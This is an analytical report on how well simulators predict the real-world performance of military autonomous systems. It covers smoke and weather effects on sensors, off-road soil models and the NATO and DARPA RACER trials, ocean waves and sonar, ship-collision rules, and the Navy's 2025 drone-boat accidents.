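For smoke and dust, engineers usually work with the mass of particles in the way. The Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986) calls the total along the line of sight the concentration path length, CL, in grams per square metre. The fraction of light that gets through is

T = exp(−α CL)

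where α, the mass extinction coefficient, depends on the material and the wavelength. Suppose α is 4 square metres per gram for visible light and 0.3 for thermal infrared. With a CL of 1, the smoke lets through about 2% of the visible light and 74% of the infrared. A screen that blinds a daylight camera might therefore barely affect a thermal one.

Particles generally scatter radiation poorly when they are much smaller than its wavelength. Many smoke particles are around a micrometre across or smaller, so they block visible light much better than infrared at 8 to 12 micrometres. Vehicle dust contains larger grains that can block both. Millimetre-wave radar passes through most smoke and dust with little loss. Composition also matters, since phosphorus smoke absorbs infrared much more strongly than fog oil does. Airfield visibility is therefore not enough to set up a simulated thermal camera,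 because particles that reduce visibility equally can affect infrared very differently.

The US Army's standard smoke model is COMBIC, the Combined Obscuration Model for Battlefield Induced Contaminants. COMBIC starts with how much material each source, such as a smoke shell, moving vehicle or fire, releases over time. It then moves each cloud with the wind and spreads it out, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve for the concentration across the cloud. Finally, it adds up the concentration between sensor and target to get CL and applies the α for the sensor's waveband. Fowler and Owens (1979) had already used a similar sequence for one type of smoke in *A Parametric Model for the Effect of White Phosphorus Smoke*.

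Real smoke has gaps that open and close within seconds, and a detector may need only one of them to find the target. A simulator that models smoke as a smooth Gaussian cloud averages out these gaps, so it can make a smoke screen look more effective than it is.

The value of α can also be wrong. The US Army's Atmospheric Sciences Lab compared theoretical values with infrared measurements from the 1970s. The two generally agreed within 30% for phosphoric and sulfuric acid smokes, but differed by factors of up to 2.5 to 10 for fog oil and for HC, a smoke made from hexachloroethane. If theory predicted 90% transmission but the true α were ten times higher, only 35% of the infrared would get through.

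These clouds are also hard to script in advance. Shirkey (2000), in *Modeling of Atmospheric Effects*, points out that natural weather can be prepared before a simulation starts, whereas smoke and dust depend on what the combatants do. A scripted smoke screen also leaves out the adjustments people make to it. In one exercise described in Army Chemical Review, two vehicles laid smoke while a third waited elsewhere in case the wind changed. A drone can also create its own obscurant when its rotors throw up dust or snow during landing. The simulator then has to recalculate the cloud as the policy acts, because a recorded video of dust wouldn't change when the drone slowed down or climbed away.

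Fires add hot spots that a thermal detector may misclassify as vehicles, and their heat makes the air shimmer. A simulator that models a fire only as a source of smoke will therefore tend to predict too few false alarms.

### Simulated and real bad weather

During their winter drives, Bijelic and colleagues recorded 1.4 million frames with cameras, lidar, radar and other sensors. They labelled about 1,000 frames in dense fog, with visibility below 100 metres, about 1,000 in light fog, and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained car detectors only on clear-weather frames and then tested them in each condition. Average precision for the easiest category of cars, in percent, was:

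| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 85 | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| Lidar only | 73 | 68 | 29 | 68 |
| Radar only | 10 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Sensors combined late | 88 | 88 | 74 | 85 |
| Sensors weighted by information content | 90 | 91 | 88 | 89 |

Combining the sensors at a late stage performed worse in dense fog than using the camera alone, because the network had learned in clear weather to rely on the lidar. This failure might not appear at all in a simulator that dimmed the camera image but left the lidar data unchanged.

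Fog may still impair the camera even though its score held steady. Bijelic and colleagues explain that traffic also changes with the weather, because fewer cars hide one another when there are fewer of them or the gaps between them are longer. If a tester added fog to the clear-weather scenes without changing the traffic, the simulated score might fall while the real one held steady, even with a perfect fog model. The tester would need to match the traffic to real foggy conditions before attributing the difference to the simulated fog.

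The same team also recorded 35,000 frames in a fog chamber, with visibility set at 30, 40 or 50 metres. A chamber allows repeated trials in known fog, but its short distances and artificial fog do not reproduce many outdoor conditions.

More recent work has mostly used simulated weather to train detectors. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a simulator that adds consistent fog to camera images and lidar data. They studied synthetic fog using a training set of 270,000 road images, and also trained detectors on synthetic fog before refining them on real fog. They concluded that varied synthetic fog is valuable preparation for real fog. *WILD SAM* combined simulated rain and snow with real lidar data from bad weather, and its detectors became more robust on real recordings.

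These results are encouraging for training, but testers would have to run the same detector in matched real and simulated fog to find out whether its score in simulated fog predicts its score in real fog.

### Bad weather in combination

Test plans often vary one condition at a time to keep the number of tests manageable. With six conditions at three levels each, this takes 13 tests, while covering every combination takes 729. But a failure may appear only when conditions are combined. If haze leaves 30% of the contrast and smoke leaves 25%, a detector that needs 10% works in either one but fails when both are present because only 7.5% remains.

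A backup sensor may fail at the same time as the main one. At dawn, a daylight camera may have too little light, fog may limit the lidar, and thermal crossover may hide a vehicle from the infrared camera. If testers examine darkness, fog and crossover separately, at least one sensor may work each time, making the system look more dependable than it is.

Even real datasets can fail to record combinations of weather conditions. When fog occurred with rain or snow, Bijelic and colleagues labelled the scene only as rainy or snowy, and they merged those two categories in their experiments. Their scores therefore don't measure how much worse a detector does when fog and snow occur together.

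Live trials also tend to take place in good weather, because wind or ice can make a drone unsafe to fly and range staff may need to keep it in sight. Zhao and colleagues chose their test day from the forecast, preferring few clouds and a large temperature swing. That suited a demonstration of thermal crossover, but validating a simulator only on such days would leave its model of bad weather almost untested. On a day with 20 km visibility, a β that is 20% too low gives a simulated contrast at 3 km of 62% instead of the true 55%, which a tester could easily overlook. On a day with 3.9 km visibility, the same error nearly doubles the simulated contrast, from 5% to 9%.

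Testers can collect some of the missing data without flying. They can leave the drone's cameras on a mast, with instruments that measure visibility and temperature, and record parked vehicles through rain, fog and snow. This tests the perception system in weather that would ground the drone, but it doesn't cover icing in flight or the dust that the drone's rotors raise.

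## Off-road terrain and ground vehicle dynamics

An off-road simulator has to model the strength of the ground as well as its shape. Rain can leave the ground soft for days after it stops blurring a camera's view. A vehicle that easily climbed a hill before the rain can bog down on it afterward, even though a lidar scan of the hill may look the same.

Car simulators can treat tarmac as a rigid surface with a coefficient of friction because it barely deforms. Off road, the wheels change the surface they run on. A vehicle may compact loose sand and make it firmer for the next one, while wet clay often gets weaker with each pass. Standing water hides its depth and the condition of the ground beneath.

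Tall grass and a boulder can both appear in lidar data as a solid object at bonnet height, but only the grass gives way when a vehicle drives into it. A simulator that models every bush as solid makes the vehicle take detours it wouldn't need in the field. Modelling every bush as flexible leaves out the stumps that some bushes hide.

### Sinkage and traction

Most off-road simulators calculate how far a wheel sinks from a relation that the vehicle engineer Mieczysław Bekker developed in the 1950s:

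p = (k_c/b + k_φ) zⁿ

Here p is the pressure under the wheel, z is the sinkage and b is the width of the contact patch. The constants k_c and k_φ describe the soil's cohesion and friction, and n describes how quickly it stiffens with depth. Engineers measure all three by pressing plates of different widths into the ground.

Suppose a two-tonne robot vehicle stands on four tyres, each 30 cm wide, that press on the soil at 50 kPa. If pressure is proportional to sinkage (n = 1), the tyres sink 5 cm into soil with a stiffness of 1,000 kN/m³ and 12.5 cm into soil with a stiffness of 400 kN/m³. With 30 cm of ground clearance, the vehicle passes over a 20 cm rock on the firmer soil but hits it on the softer soil.

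Sinkage also slows the vehicle, because it uses energy pressing ruts into the soil. With n = 1, the drag is ½pz times the total width of the ruts. If the rear tyres follow the front ones without sinking further, the drag is about 750 newtons on the firmer soil and 1,875 on the softer. A vehicle with 15 kilowatts available to overcome this drag could reach 20 metres a second on the firmer soil and 8 on the softer.

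The vehicle's planner uses such speeds to choose a route. It divides the ground into cells, gives each a score, such as the time needed to cross it, and searches for the path with the lowest total score. Crossing 100 metres of the softer soil takes 12.5 seconds, while a 200-metre detour over the firmer soil takes 10, so the planner should choose the detour. If the simulator treats all the soil as firm, the straight route appears to take 5 seconds, and the planner sends the vehicle into the soft patch.

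Traction depends on a second relation, which Janosi and Hanamoto published in 1961:

τ = (c + p tan φ)(1 − exp(−j/K))

The shear stress τ is the grip per unit area, c is the soil's cohesion, and φ is its friction angle. The second bracket describes how grip builds up as the tyre drags the soil through a distance j. When j equals K, the tyre has 63% of the available grip.

A simulator needs both relations to predict stopping distance. If c is 5 kPa and φ is 30°, the vehicle can brake to a stop from 10 metres a second in about 7.1 metres on the firmer soil. If only the stiffness dropped to 400 kN/m³, it would stop in 6.6 metres, because the deeper ruts add drag. But wet soil often loses shear strength too. With c at 10 kPa and φ at 10°, stopping takes 10.8 metres. A simulator that models wet soil as softer but not weaker therefore predicts that stopping distance will fall when it actually rises.

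A tyre on soil always slips a little because it has to move the soil to get grip. At 20% slip, the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres while the vehicle advances 8. Software that estimates position from wheel rotation then overestimates the distance by 25%. This error never appears if the simulator gives the software the vehicle's exact position.

The exponent n matters most when engineers move the software to a heavier vehicle. If the pressure doubles from 50 to 100 kPa, sinkage increases from 5 cm to 10 cm with n = 1, but to 20 cm with n = 0.5. Engineers can't determine which value of n is correct from trials with the lighter vehicle alone, because those are all at 50 kPa.

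### Fast and slow soil models

The oldest widely used tool is the NATO Reference Mobility Model (NRMM). It consists largely of formulas fitted to vehicle trials in the late 1960s and 1970s, so it needs little computing. Jayakumar, Hoenlinger and colleagues, in *Cooperative Demonstration of Technology (CDT) for Next-Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model (NG-NRMM)*, consider it useful for comparing existing vehicles, or new ones that resemble them, but advise against using it for vehicles with radically different technology, such as active suspension. It ignores turning and sideways motion, and its predictions can be wrong outside the conditions of the original trials.

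Simple terramechanics models combine relations like Bekker's with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, and some run in real time or faster. Chrono, an open-source physics simulator, includes one that deforms the ground as wheels pass over it. *Modeling of Terrain Deformation by a Grouser Wheel for Lunar Rover Simulation* describes this model's use as limited to fields a few metres across. Larger fields take more computation because the mesh has to be finer than the tyre's contact patch. At a spacing of 5 cm, a field 100 metres square needs about 4 million points.

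Complex terramechanics models calculate the motion of the soil, either as separate particles or as a continuous material. They can reproduce soil that flows sideways or piles up in front of a wheel, which Bekker's relation leaves out. However, as *Modeling of Terrain Deformation by a Grouser Wheel for Lunar Rover Simulation* (2024) explains, particle models are too slow to run in real time with control and navigation software in the loop. Researchers are trying to make complex models faster, for example in *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025). *A physics-based sensor simulation environment for lunar ground operations* (2024) cites another option, which is to run a detailed model through a virtual plate test and use the results to calibrate a faster one.

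### NATO's comparison at the Keweenaw Research Center

In 2018 a NATO group compared all three classes of model with a real vehicle. The group had 71 members from 15 nations and was developing a successor to NRMM that would be a set of standards and benchmarks instead of a single program. The tests took place at the Keweenaw Research Center in Michigan, where the group presented the results that September.

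The vehicle was the FED-Alpha, a four-seat prototype that performs much like a Humvee. The center's staff measured the soil and recorded the vehicle's performance, then split the data into one set for calibrating the models and another for testing them. Companies and research institutes from several countries modeled the vehicle and predicted the results of each test. The US Army ran the old NRMM for comparison.

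Jayakumar and colleagues describe most of the errors in words. In the table, "pull" is the force a vehicle has left for towing or climbing after overcoming its own resistance.

| Test | NRMM | Next-generation models |
|---|---|---|
| Cornering and lane changes | Could not simulate them | Simulated them |
| Pull in wet, fine-grained soil | Predicted it well | Predicted it |
| Pull in dry, fine-grained soil | Predicted it poorly | Predicted it |
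| Pull in dry, coarse sand | Predicted it poorly | Predicted it poorly, even with complex models |
| Climbing a sand slope of up to 30% | Large variation | Simple models struggled; complex ones did better |
| Mixed cross-country course | Average speed too high | Within 25% of the measured speed on over 75% of segments |

The newer models clearly did better, but their agreement with the live results partly reflects later corrections. After comparing their predictions with those results, developers improved details in the models, such as the vehicle's mass, suspension and tyres, and ran the simulations again. A force that wants to know whether a vehicle can cross a valley it hasn't reached yet won't have live results from that valley to correct its model against.

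The cross-country result also provides little evidence about the models' accuracy on the worst ground. The course had 14 segments, so the models were within 25% on at least 11 and may have been further off on up to three. Larger errors on a few segments hardly matter for an average speed, but a vehicle that gets stuck in one segment doesn't finish the course.

Human behaviour accounts for some of the difference in speed. The simulated drivers tended to go faster because they lacked a test driver's sense of what speed was safe. This part of the discrepancy would change if software also drove the real vehicle, a case the demonstration did not examine. The NATO project had a working group on intelligent vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering's *Predicting Mobility in MILITARY OPERATIONAL SCENARIOS*, but the demonstration's list of technical areas did not include its subject. Jayakumar and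 colleagues recommended reviving it.

They also listed conditions that the models still handled badly or not at all, including vegetation, moisture, layered soil, repeated passes, snow and frozen ground. Even a perfect soil model would need soil data, and measurements at scattered points leave most of an area unmeasured. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the soil's properties from how the vehicle's wheels behave.

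Of 69 people who returned a survey after the demonstration, 47 said it had convinced them of the new approach's worth, 19 said maybe and 3 said no. The organisers wrote that the approach "holds the promise" of cutting prediction errors tenfold, but the results they reported do not show an improvement that large.

### Autonomy software in simulated terrain

Engineers who test autonomy software in a soil simulation usually have to simplify something else. *Reinforcement Learning Compensated Model Predictive Control for Off-road Driving* (2024) used Chrono to train and evaluate controllers for a military-style vehicle on rigid ground and three kinds of deformable soil. On soft soil, the simulated vehicle had rigid tyres because simulating deformable tyres as well would have made training impractically slow. It also received its exact position and speed. Changing the soil tests whether a controller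 can cope with ground it did not train on, but training and evaluation used the same simulator, so any error in its tyre or soil equations affected both.

*Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) examined how well software labels lidar points as ground, vegetation and other classes when the lidar or the surroundings change. It used real recordings and simulated scenes from MAVS, Mississippi State University's simulator for on-road and off-road driving. In MAVS, the researchers could change the plant species between training and testing while keeping the virtual sensor the same, which is hard to arrange outdoors. However, the simulated scenes did not replicate the real ones, so the scores don't measure MAVS's sim-to-real gap. They also don't show whether a vehicle could have driven through the labelled plants.

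Computing clusters let testers simulate more conditions. *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024) ran an autonomous light tactical vehicle through many simulated cases, using a framework that can vary the weather, time of day, sensor placement and network delay. Running more cases can't reveal an error common to all of them, such as simulated soil that is always too firm.

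None of these experiments is a paired test like those at Keweenaw. A paired test of autonomy would have to record soil conditions, the vehicle's sensor data and the route its software chose. Otherwise, testers couldn't tell whether a slow run came from soft soil, a misclassified bush or an overcautious planner.

### RACER

The largest recent body of field evidence comes from Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2021. According to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), the aim was to drive off road at speeds that keep pace with human drivers. Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory each developed software. Programme manager Stuart Young told Inside Autonomous Vehicles that DARPA gave the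 teams vehicles with the same performance, sensors and computers, which let it compare their software with one another's and with human drivers.

Simulation supplemented field testing. DARPA hired Duality Robotics and Intel-Federal to build virtual environments that would let teams test "portions of their autonomy stacks" with less time and money spent in the field, according to ASDNews' *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal* (2022). Teams still had to test the whole vehicle in repeated field experiments. The vehicles also supplied training data, and their sensors produced four terabytes an hour, according to DARPA (2022).

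The third experiment, at Fort Irwin in California, produced the most detailed figures. Teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles each and reached about 25 miles an hour, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle*. The vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of only 10 miles an hour, because rocks, bushes, ditches and trees slowed them. A simulator that models the engine well but includes too few obstacles might match the top speed and still badly underestimate mission time.

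DARPA (2023) quoted Young as saying that the teams had increased their speeds and reduced interaction with the vehicles during runs. An intervention rate would be more useful, but 246 miles is a short distance for estimating one. Even if nobody had intervened, the result would have ruled out only rates worse than about one intervention every 82 miles, with 95% confidence, and it would have combined runs using different teams' software.

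In 2024 RACER added a 12-ton, 20-foot tracked vehicle that uses skid steering, turning by driving the tracks on each side at different speeds (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024). The original vehicles weighed two tons and steered with their front wheels (Overt Defense, *DARPA’s RACER Program Successfully Demonstrates Off-Road Capabilities for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Tracks scrape sideways across the soil in a skid turn, so the turn depends much more on the soil's shear strength than one made with front-wheel steering. Perception software may carry over between the two vehicles fairly well, but a motion model calibrated on the smaller one would not.

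By early 2026 the programme was nearly over. In late 2025, soldiers had used the small vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise against live opponents, and the large one had carried a mine-clearing charge in a demonstration. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports both events without giving speeds or intervention rates, and it is partly an appeal to private investors. The events are good evidence that the software works outside the laboratory, but they don't show how closely RACER's simulators predicted its behaviour.

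DARPA says that retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. A unit could therefore collect data on arrival and correct the software for soil and vegetation that nobody simulated, which makes retraining a practical remedy. But the retrained model is not the one that testers approved, and a day leaves little time to check whether it still performs well on the old terrain.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

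The US Army planned to put off-road autonomy into service with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Four teams, led by McQ, Textron Systems, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense, competed to build it. The Army intended to decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028. It bought the autonomy software separately, explaining that a single end-to-end solution could tie it to the wrong system (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress had concerns about this approach.

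The Army assessed off-road autonomy software in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official with access to the results, who said afterwards that the work was moving forward but that "industry is nowhere near where people think". The remark comes without figures for speed, terrain or interventions, so it doesn't show whether the software had done better in simulation or had never been good enough.

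The Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025. Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the competition, according to *Is the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?*. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported the decision a day after the Army announced a wider shake-up that also affected other vehicles, so the cancellation is weak evidence about the autonomy itself. The Army soon asked industry about a commercial robotic vehicle instead, seeking prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" before deciding on production, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*.

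By December 2025 the Army was reorganising its work on ground autonomy. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that some vendors were very good off road, others were very good on roads, and others supplied functions that the Army could layer on top. If the Army combines their products, testers will need to repeat the off-road trials with the complete vehicle, because a planner that worked well with one vendor's obstacle detector may stop unnecessarily for bushes when paired with another's.

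## Waves, underwater sound and ship traffic

The sea moves constantly, and within a few seconds waves can tilt a boat's sensors and hide another boat behind a crest. A maritime simulator has to model this motion, as well as how sound travels underwater if the vessel uses sonar and how other crews behave if it sails near traffic.

### From waves to roll and slamming

Simulators describe the sea by a wave spectrum, S(ω), which gives the energy at each wave frequency ω. The Pierson–Moskowitz spectrum describes open ocean after a long, steady wind. JONSWAP, fitted to North Sea measurements, describes a sea that is still growing, with its energy in a narrower band. To produce a moving surface, the simulator adds up many sine waves:

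η(t) = Σ √(2 S(ωᵢ) Δω) cos(ωᵢt + φᵢ)

Here η is the height of the water at one point, Δω is the spacing between frequencies and each φᵢ is a random starting phase.

Forecasts usually give the significant wave height, Hs, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. In deep water, the chance that a given wave is higher than h is about exp(−2h²/Hs²), and the largest of N waves is most likely to be about Hs√(½ ln N) high. If Hs is 2 metres and a wave passes every six seconds, the largest wave is most likely to be about 3.0 metres high over 10 minutes (100 waves) and 3.7 metres over an hour and 40 minutes (1,000 waves).

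Short runs can therefore miss the largest waves. Suppose any wave above 3.5 metres capsizes a boat. The boat would survive about 80% of 10-minute runs but only 11% of the longer ones. A tester who made three 10-minute runs would have about an even chance of seeing no capsize.

Longer runs don't help if the simulated sea repeats itself. When the surface is a sum of sine waves with evenly spaced frequencies, its motion at a fixed point repeats every 2π/Δω seconds, where Δω is the spacing. A spacing of 0.02 radians per second gives a cycle of just over five minutes, so a stationary vessel keeps meeting the same 52 or so waves. Uneven spacing avoids this. Adding sine waves also makes crests and troughs mirror images of each other, while steep real waves have sharper crests and sometimes break.

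For small motions, a hull model predicts the vessel's motion by multiplying the wave spectrum by the square of the hull's response at each frequency. Roll is greatest near the hull's natural roll frequency, where damping limits it. Much of the damping comes from eddies around the hull, which standard wave calculations leave out. Engineers therefore often measure damping by tilting a model hull in a tank and recording how quickly the rolling dies down. If the real damping is half what the simulator assumes, regular waves at the natural frequency that roll the simulated vessel 10° will roll the real one about 20°.

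The size of the hull determines which part of the wave spectrum a simulator must reproduce accurately. A hull pitches strongly in waves about as long as itself or somewhat longer. For a 55-metre ship, these waves have periods of about six seconds or more, but for a 5-metre boat the periods start at under two seconds. Two simulated seas with the same significant wave height can therefore produce similar motion in the ship but very different motion in the boat. Speed also matters, because a boat heading into six-second waves at 10 metres a second meets one every 2.9 seconds.

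Slamming, when the bow leaves the water and hits it again, is too abrupt for this kind of model. In a theory Herbert Wagner published in 1932, the peak pressure on a V-shaped hull is proportional to v²/tan²β, where v is the impact speed and β is the angle between the hull's bottom and the water. If β is normally 20° and the boat lands with a 10° roll, one side hits at 10° and the peak pressure there is over four times as high as in a level landing. A simulator that simulates pitch and roll separately would not capture this increase.

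The same waves can't be reproduced at sea, so a paired test there usually has to compare statistics. Suppose a boat's significant roll (the average of the largest third of its rolls) is 11° in a sea trial and 10° in simulation, with 100 rolls in each. Even if successive rolls were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 5%, and their difference one of about 7%, so the 1° discrepancy could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 rolls in each, the standard error of the difference would drop below 2%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

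### Cameras and radar above the water

A boat's roll and pitch also affect what its sensors measure. A camera can estimate the distance to another boat from how far below the horizontal its waterline appears. From 3 metres up, the waterline of a boat 500 metres away appears 0.34° below the horizontal. If the camera's measured pitch is wrong by 0.1°, the estimate becomes about 390 or 705 metres, depending on the direction of the error. A simulator that supplies the camera's exact pitch removes this error, which is largest when the boat is moving violently.

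When a boat slams into a wave, the impact jolts the hull and tends to throw spray over the camera. If the simulator adds spray at random times instead, the boat will usually have either a clear view or steady motion, whereas in a real head sea it may lose both at once.

Radar has to pick out a boat's echo from sea clutter, the echoes from the waves. A simple model treats clutter as random noise of constant average strength. In real clutter, the average itself rises and falls as waves pass, which produces more strong spikes. If engineers set the detection threshold so that simple noise exceeds it in 1 of every 10,000 radar cells, spiky clutter of the same average power (a K-distribution with a shape parameter of 1) exceeds it in about 75. On a scan of 100,000 cells, the radar would report about 750 false targets instead of 10. Raising the threshold to remove these false targets also makes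 the radar miss small boats.

### Sound below the water

Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so underwater vehicles rely on sound. It travels at about 1,500 metres a second, and faster in warmer, saltier or deeper water. The sound-speed profile records how the speed changes with depth. Sound bends towards the slower water, and where the speed changes steadily, a nearly horizontal ray follows an arc of radius

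R = c/g

where c is the sound speed and g is its change per metre of depth.

This bending creates shadow zones that little direct sound reaches. Suppose the speed falls by 0.1 metres a second for each metre of depth, which takes a cooling of roughly 3 to 4 °C over 100 metres. R is then 15 km. The ray that marks the edge of the shadow rises from the sonar, just grazes the surface and curves down again. It reaches a target's depth at a horizontal distance of

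√(2Rd₁) + √(2Rd₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the depths of the sonar and the target. For a sonar at 20 metres and a target at 50 metres, the shadow begins 2.0 km away. If the simulator's gradient is half the true one, its shadow begins at 2.8 km, so a target at 2.4 km is detectable in simulation and probably hidden in the sea.

A profile measured in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, because the sun warms the surface and slow waves inside the ocean raise and lower the boundary between warm and cold water. The seabed adds another unknown. Some sound enters the shadow by bouncing off the bottom, and a hard bottom reflects much more of it than soft mud. If each bounce weakens the sound by 2 decibels over sand and 6 over mud, then after five bounces the sound is 100 times weaker over mud than over sand. Charts rarely give the seabed's acoustic properties in enough detail to show which figure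 applies.

No common tool models every part of this problem:

| Tool | Vehicle and sensors | Treatment of sound |
|---|---|---|
| HoloOcean, built on the Unreal game engine | Underwater vehicles with cameras and several kinds of sonar | Detailed sonar images, with noise, surface materials and some multiple reflections |
| Stonefish, a marine robotics library | Buoyancy and drag calculated from the vehicle's shape, with waves, currents, cameras and sonar | Sonar images from the geometry of the scene |
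| Bellhop, an acoustic ray-tracing program | None | Bending through a sound-speed profile, with losses at the surface and seabed |

HoloOcean and Stonefish build their sonar images mainly from straight paths, which is reasonable at short range. With a radius of curvature R of 15 km, a ray that starts out horizontal drops by only 8 cm over 50 metres, but by 133 metres over 2 km. The two simulators could therefore suit tests of a pier-inspection robot, while tests of submarine detection need a propagation model such as Bellhop. Testers can also use Bellhop to calculate signal strengths for a vehicle simulator, but the accuracy of the results is limited by the sound-speed profile and seabed data they supply.

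### Other ships and the collision regulations

The international collision regulations of 1972 set the rules for how ships avoid each other. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When they cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the second vessel normally holds its course and speed. The regulations require action "in ample time" but don't specify a distance. They also allow ships to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

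The rules for avoiding collisions at sea leave much to the judgement of whoever is steering. A vessel that is supposed to hold its course may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rules for crossing and head-on meetings cover two vessels at a time, so a ship among several others may have to give way to one and hold its course for another. Real crews also agree by radio to pass on the unusual side, a small sailing boat may keep clear of a tanker that ought to give way to it, and some people at the helm aren't looking.

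Many simulated ships always follow the rules, which leaves the hardest part of the software untested. For example, an uncrewed boat might hold its course until a collision is 60 seconds away, then make an emergency turn. If every simulated ship gives way four minutes ahead, 500 crossings will never trigger that turn, whereas 500 real crossings would trigger it about 10 times if 2% of crews fail to give way. The boat could complete every simulated crossing safely even if its emergency turn would steer it into the other ship.

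Replaying recorded traffic includes real misbehaviour, but the recorded ships can't respond to the boat under test. Small craft often don't broadcast their positions, so they may be missing from the recordings. Testers can instead give each simulated crew a probability of reacting late, turning the wrong way or not reacting, and check those probabilities against radar and video of real encounters.

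Sea trials may not fill this gap either. The US Navy tests many of its drone boats off Ventura County, California, where some areas are closed off for safe demonstrations, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Closing an area protects the public, but it also keeps out the outside boats whose behaviour is hardest to simulate.

### Long voyages without a crew

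The Navy's long trials mainly test whether machinery and software keep working. By early 2019 Sea Hunter, a 132-foot trimaran that began as a DARPA project, had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a resident crew, although people from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check its machinery. In 2026 the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled a later vessel, Seahawk, at sea (Barrett, 2026, *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*).

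Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes a smaller boat, a T38 Devil Ray, that operated for 192 hours off California with nobody aboard and no chase boat. It travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for an extended period and returned by itself. This is good evidence that the boat can complete such a mission, but only weak evidence of its reliability, because a boat that broke down once a month on average would still have a 77% chance of running for 192 hours without a breakdown.

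Defiant, a 180-foot DARPA vessel with no accommodation for people, has a much harder reliability target. DARPA designed it to operate at sea for up to a year with no one aboard. In Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*, an engineer at its builder, Serco, gave the goal as 90% reliability over that year. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the programme would need 29 consecutive year-long voyages without a failure. One ship can't complete that many, so any claim to have met the goal will depend on component tests and models of how parts fail.

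Defiant reached the Pacific for its extended demonstration in September 2025, according to MilitaryLeak's *USX-1 Defiant Begins Extended At-Sea Demonstration Under US Navy NOMARS Program* (2025). DARPA says the ship can operate without degradation in sea state 5 and has refuelled and docked autonomously (Army Recognition's *How USX-1 Defiant unmanned surface vessels reshape US naval power*). Sea state 5 means a significant wave height of 2.5 to 4 metres. At the upper end, the largest of 1,000 waves would be about 7.4 metres high, so the claim is much stronger if the ship spent days in such seas rather than minutes. By March 2026 Defiant was off Long Beach testing improvements to its autonomy and control software (DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026)). Its earlier voyages are still good evidence about the hull and engines, but weaker evidence about the new software.

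### The Navy's drone-boat failures in 2025

Three failures in Navy tests of small drone boats became public in 2025. In May, during an attempt to launch 30 boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed boats to shore until 9 the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless the software configuration was corrected. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

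Idling can be a sensible response for one boat in open water, but a dozen idle boats obstruct everyone else in the exercise. A simulation that checked only whether each boat stopped safely could have passed all of them.

On 23 June, a drone boat being towed in a California harbour started its engine, capsized the towboat and threw its captain into the water. He declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on the autonomy mode. The drone, a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) built by BlackSea and running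 L3Harris software, then tried to stay 80 metres from every other object while still tied to the towboat.

That rule would work well in a simulator where every vessel moves freely, but adding a towline to the scenario would have exposed the conflict. The rule doesn't explain why the drone later turned back towards the capsized boat, which Manson says remains unclear. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

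In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side and vaulted over its deck, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn. BlackSea built one of the boats and its rival Saronic built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave before riding up over the stalled one.

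One unnamed person told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined in both the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The reported causes divide as follows:

| Incident | Software | Communication | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, idled boats | Boats rejected inputs; sailors blamed the configuration | None reported | None reported |
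| June, capsizing | Stand-off rule took no account of the towline | Breakdown between onboard and external software, per one unnamed source | Mistaken message released the safety lock |
| July, collision | A glitch on the stalled boat | Same unnamed source | Human error, without details |

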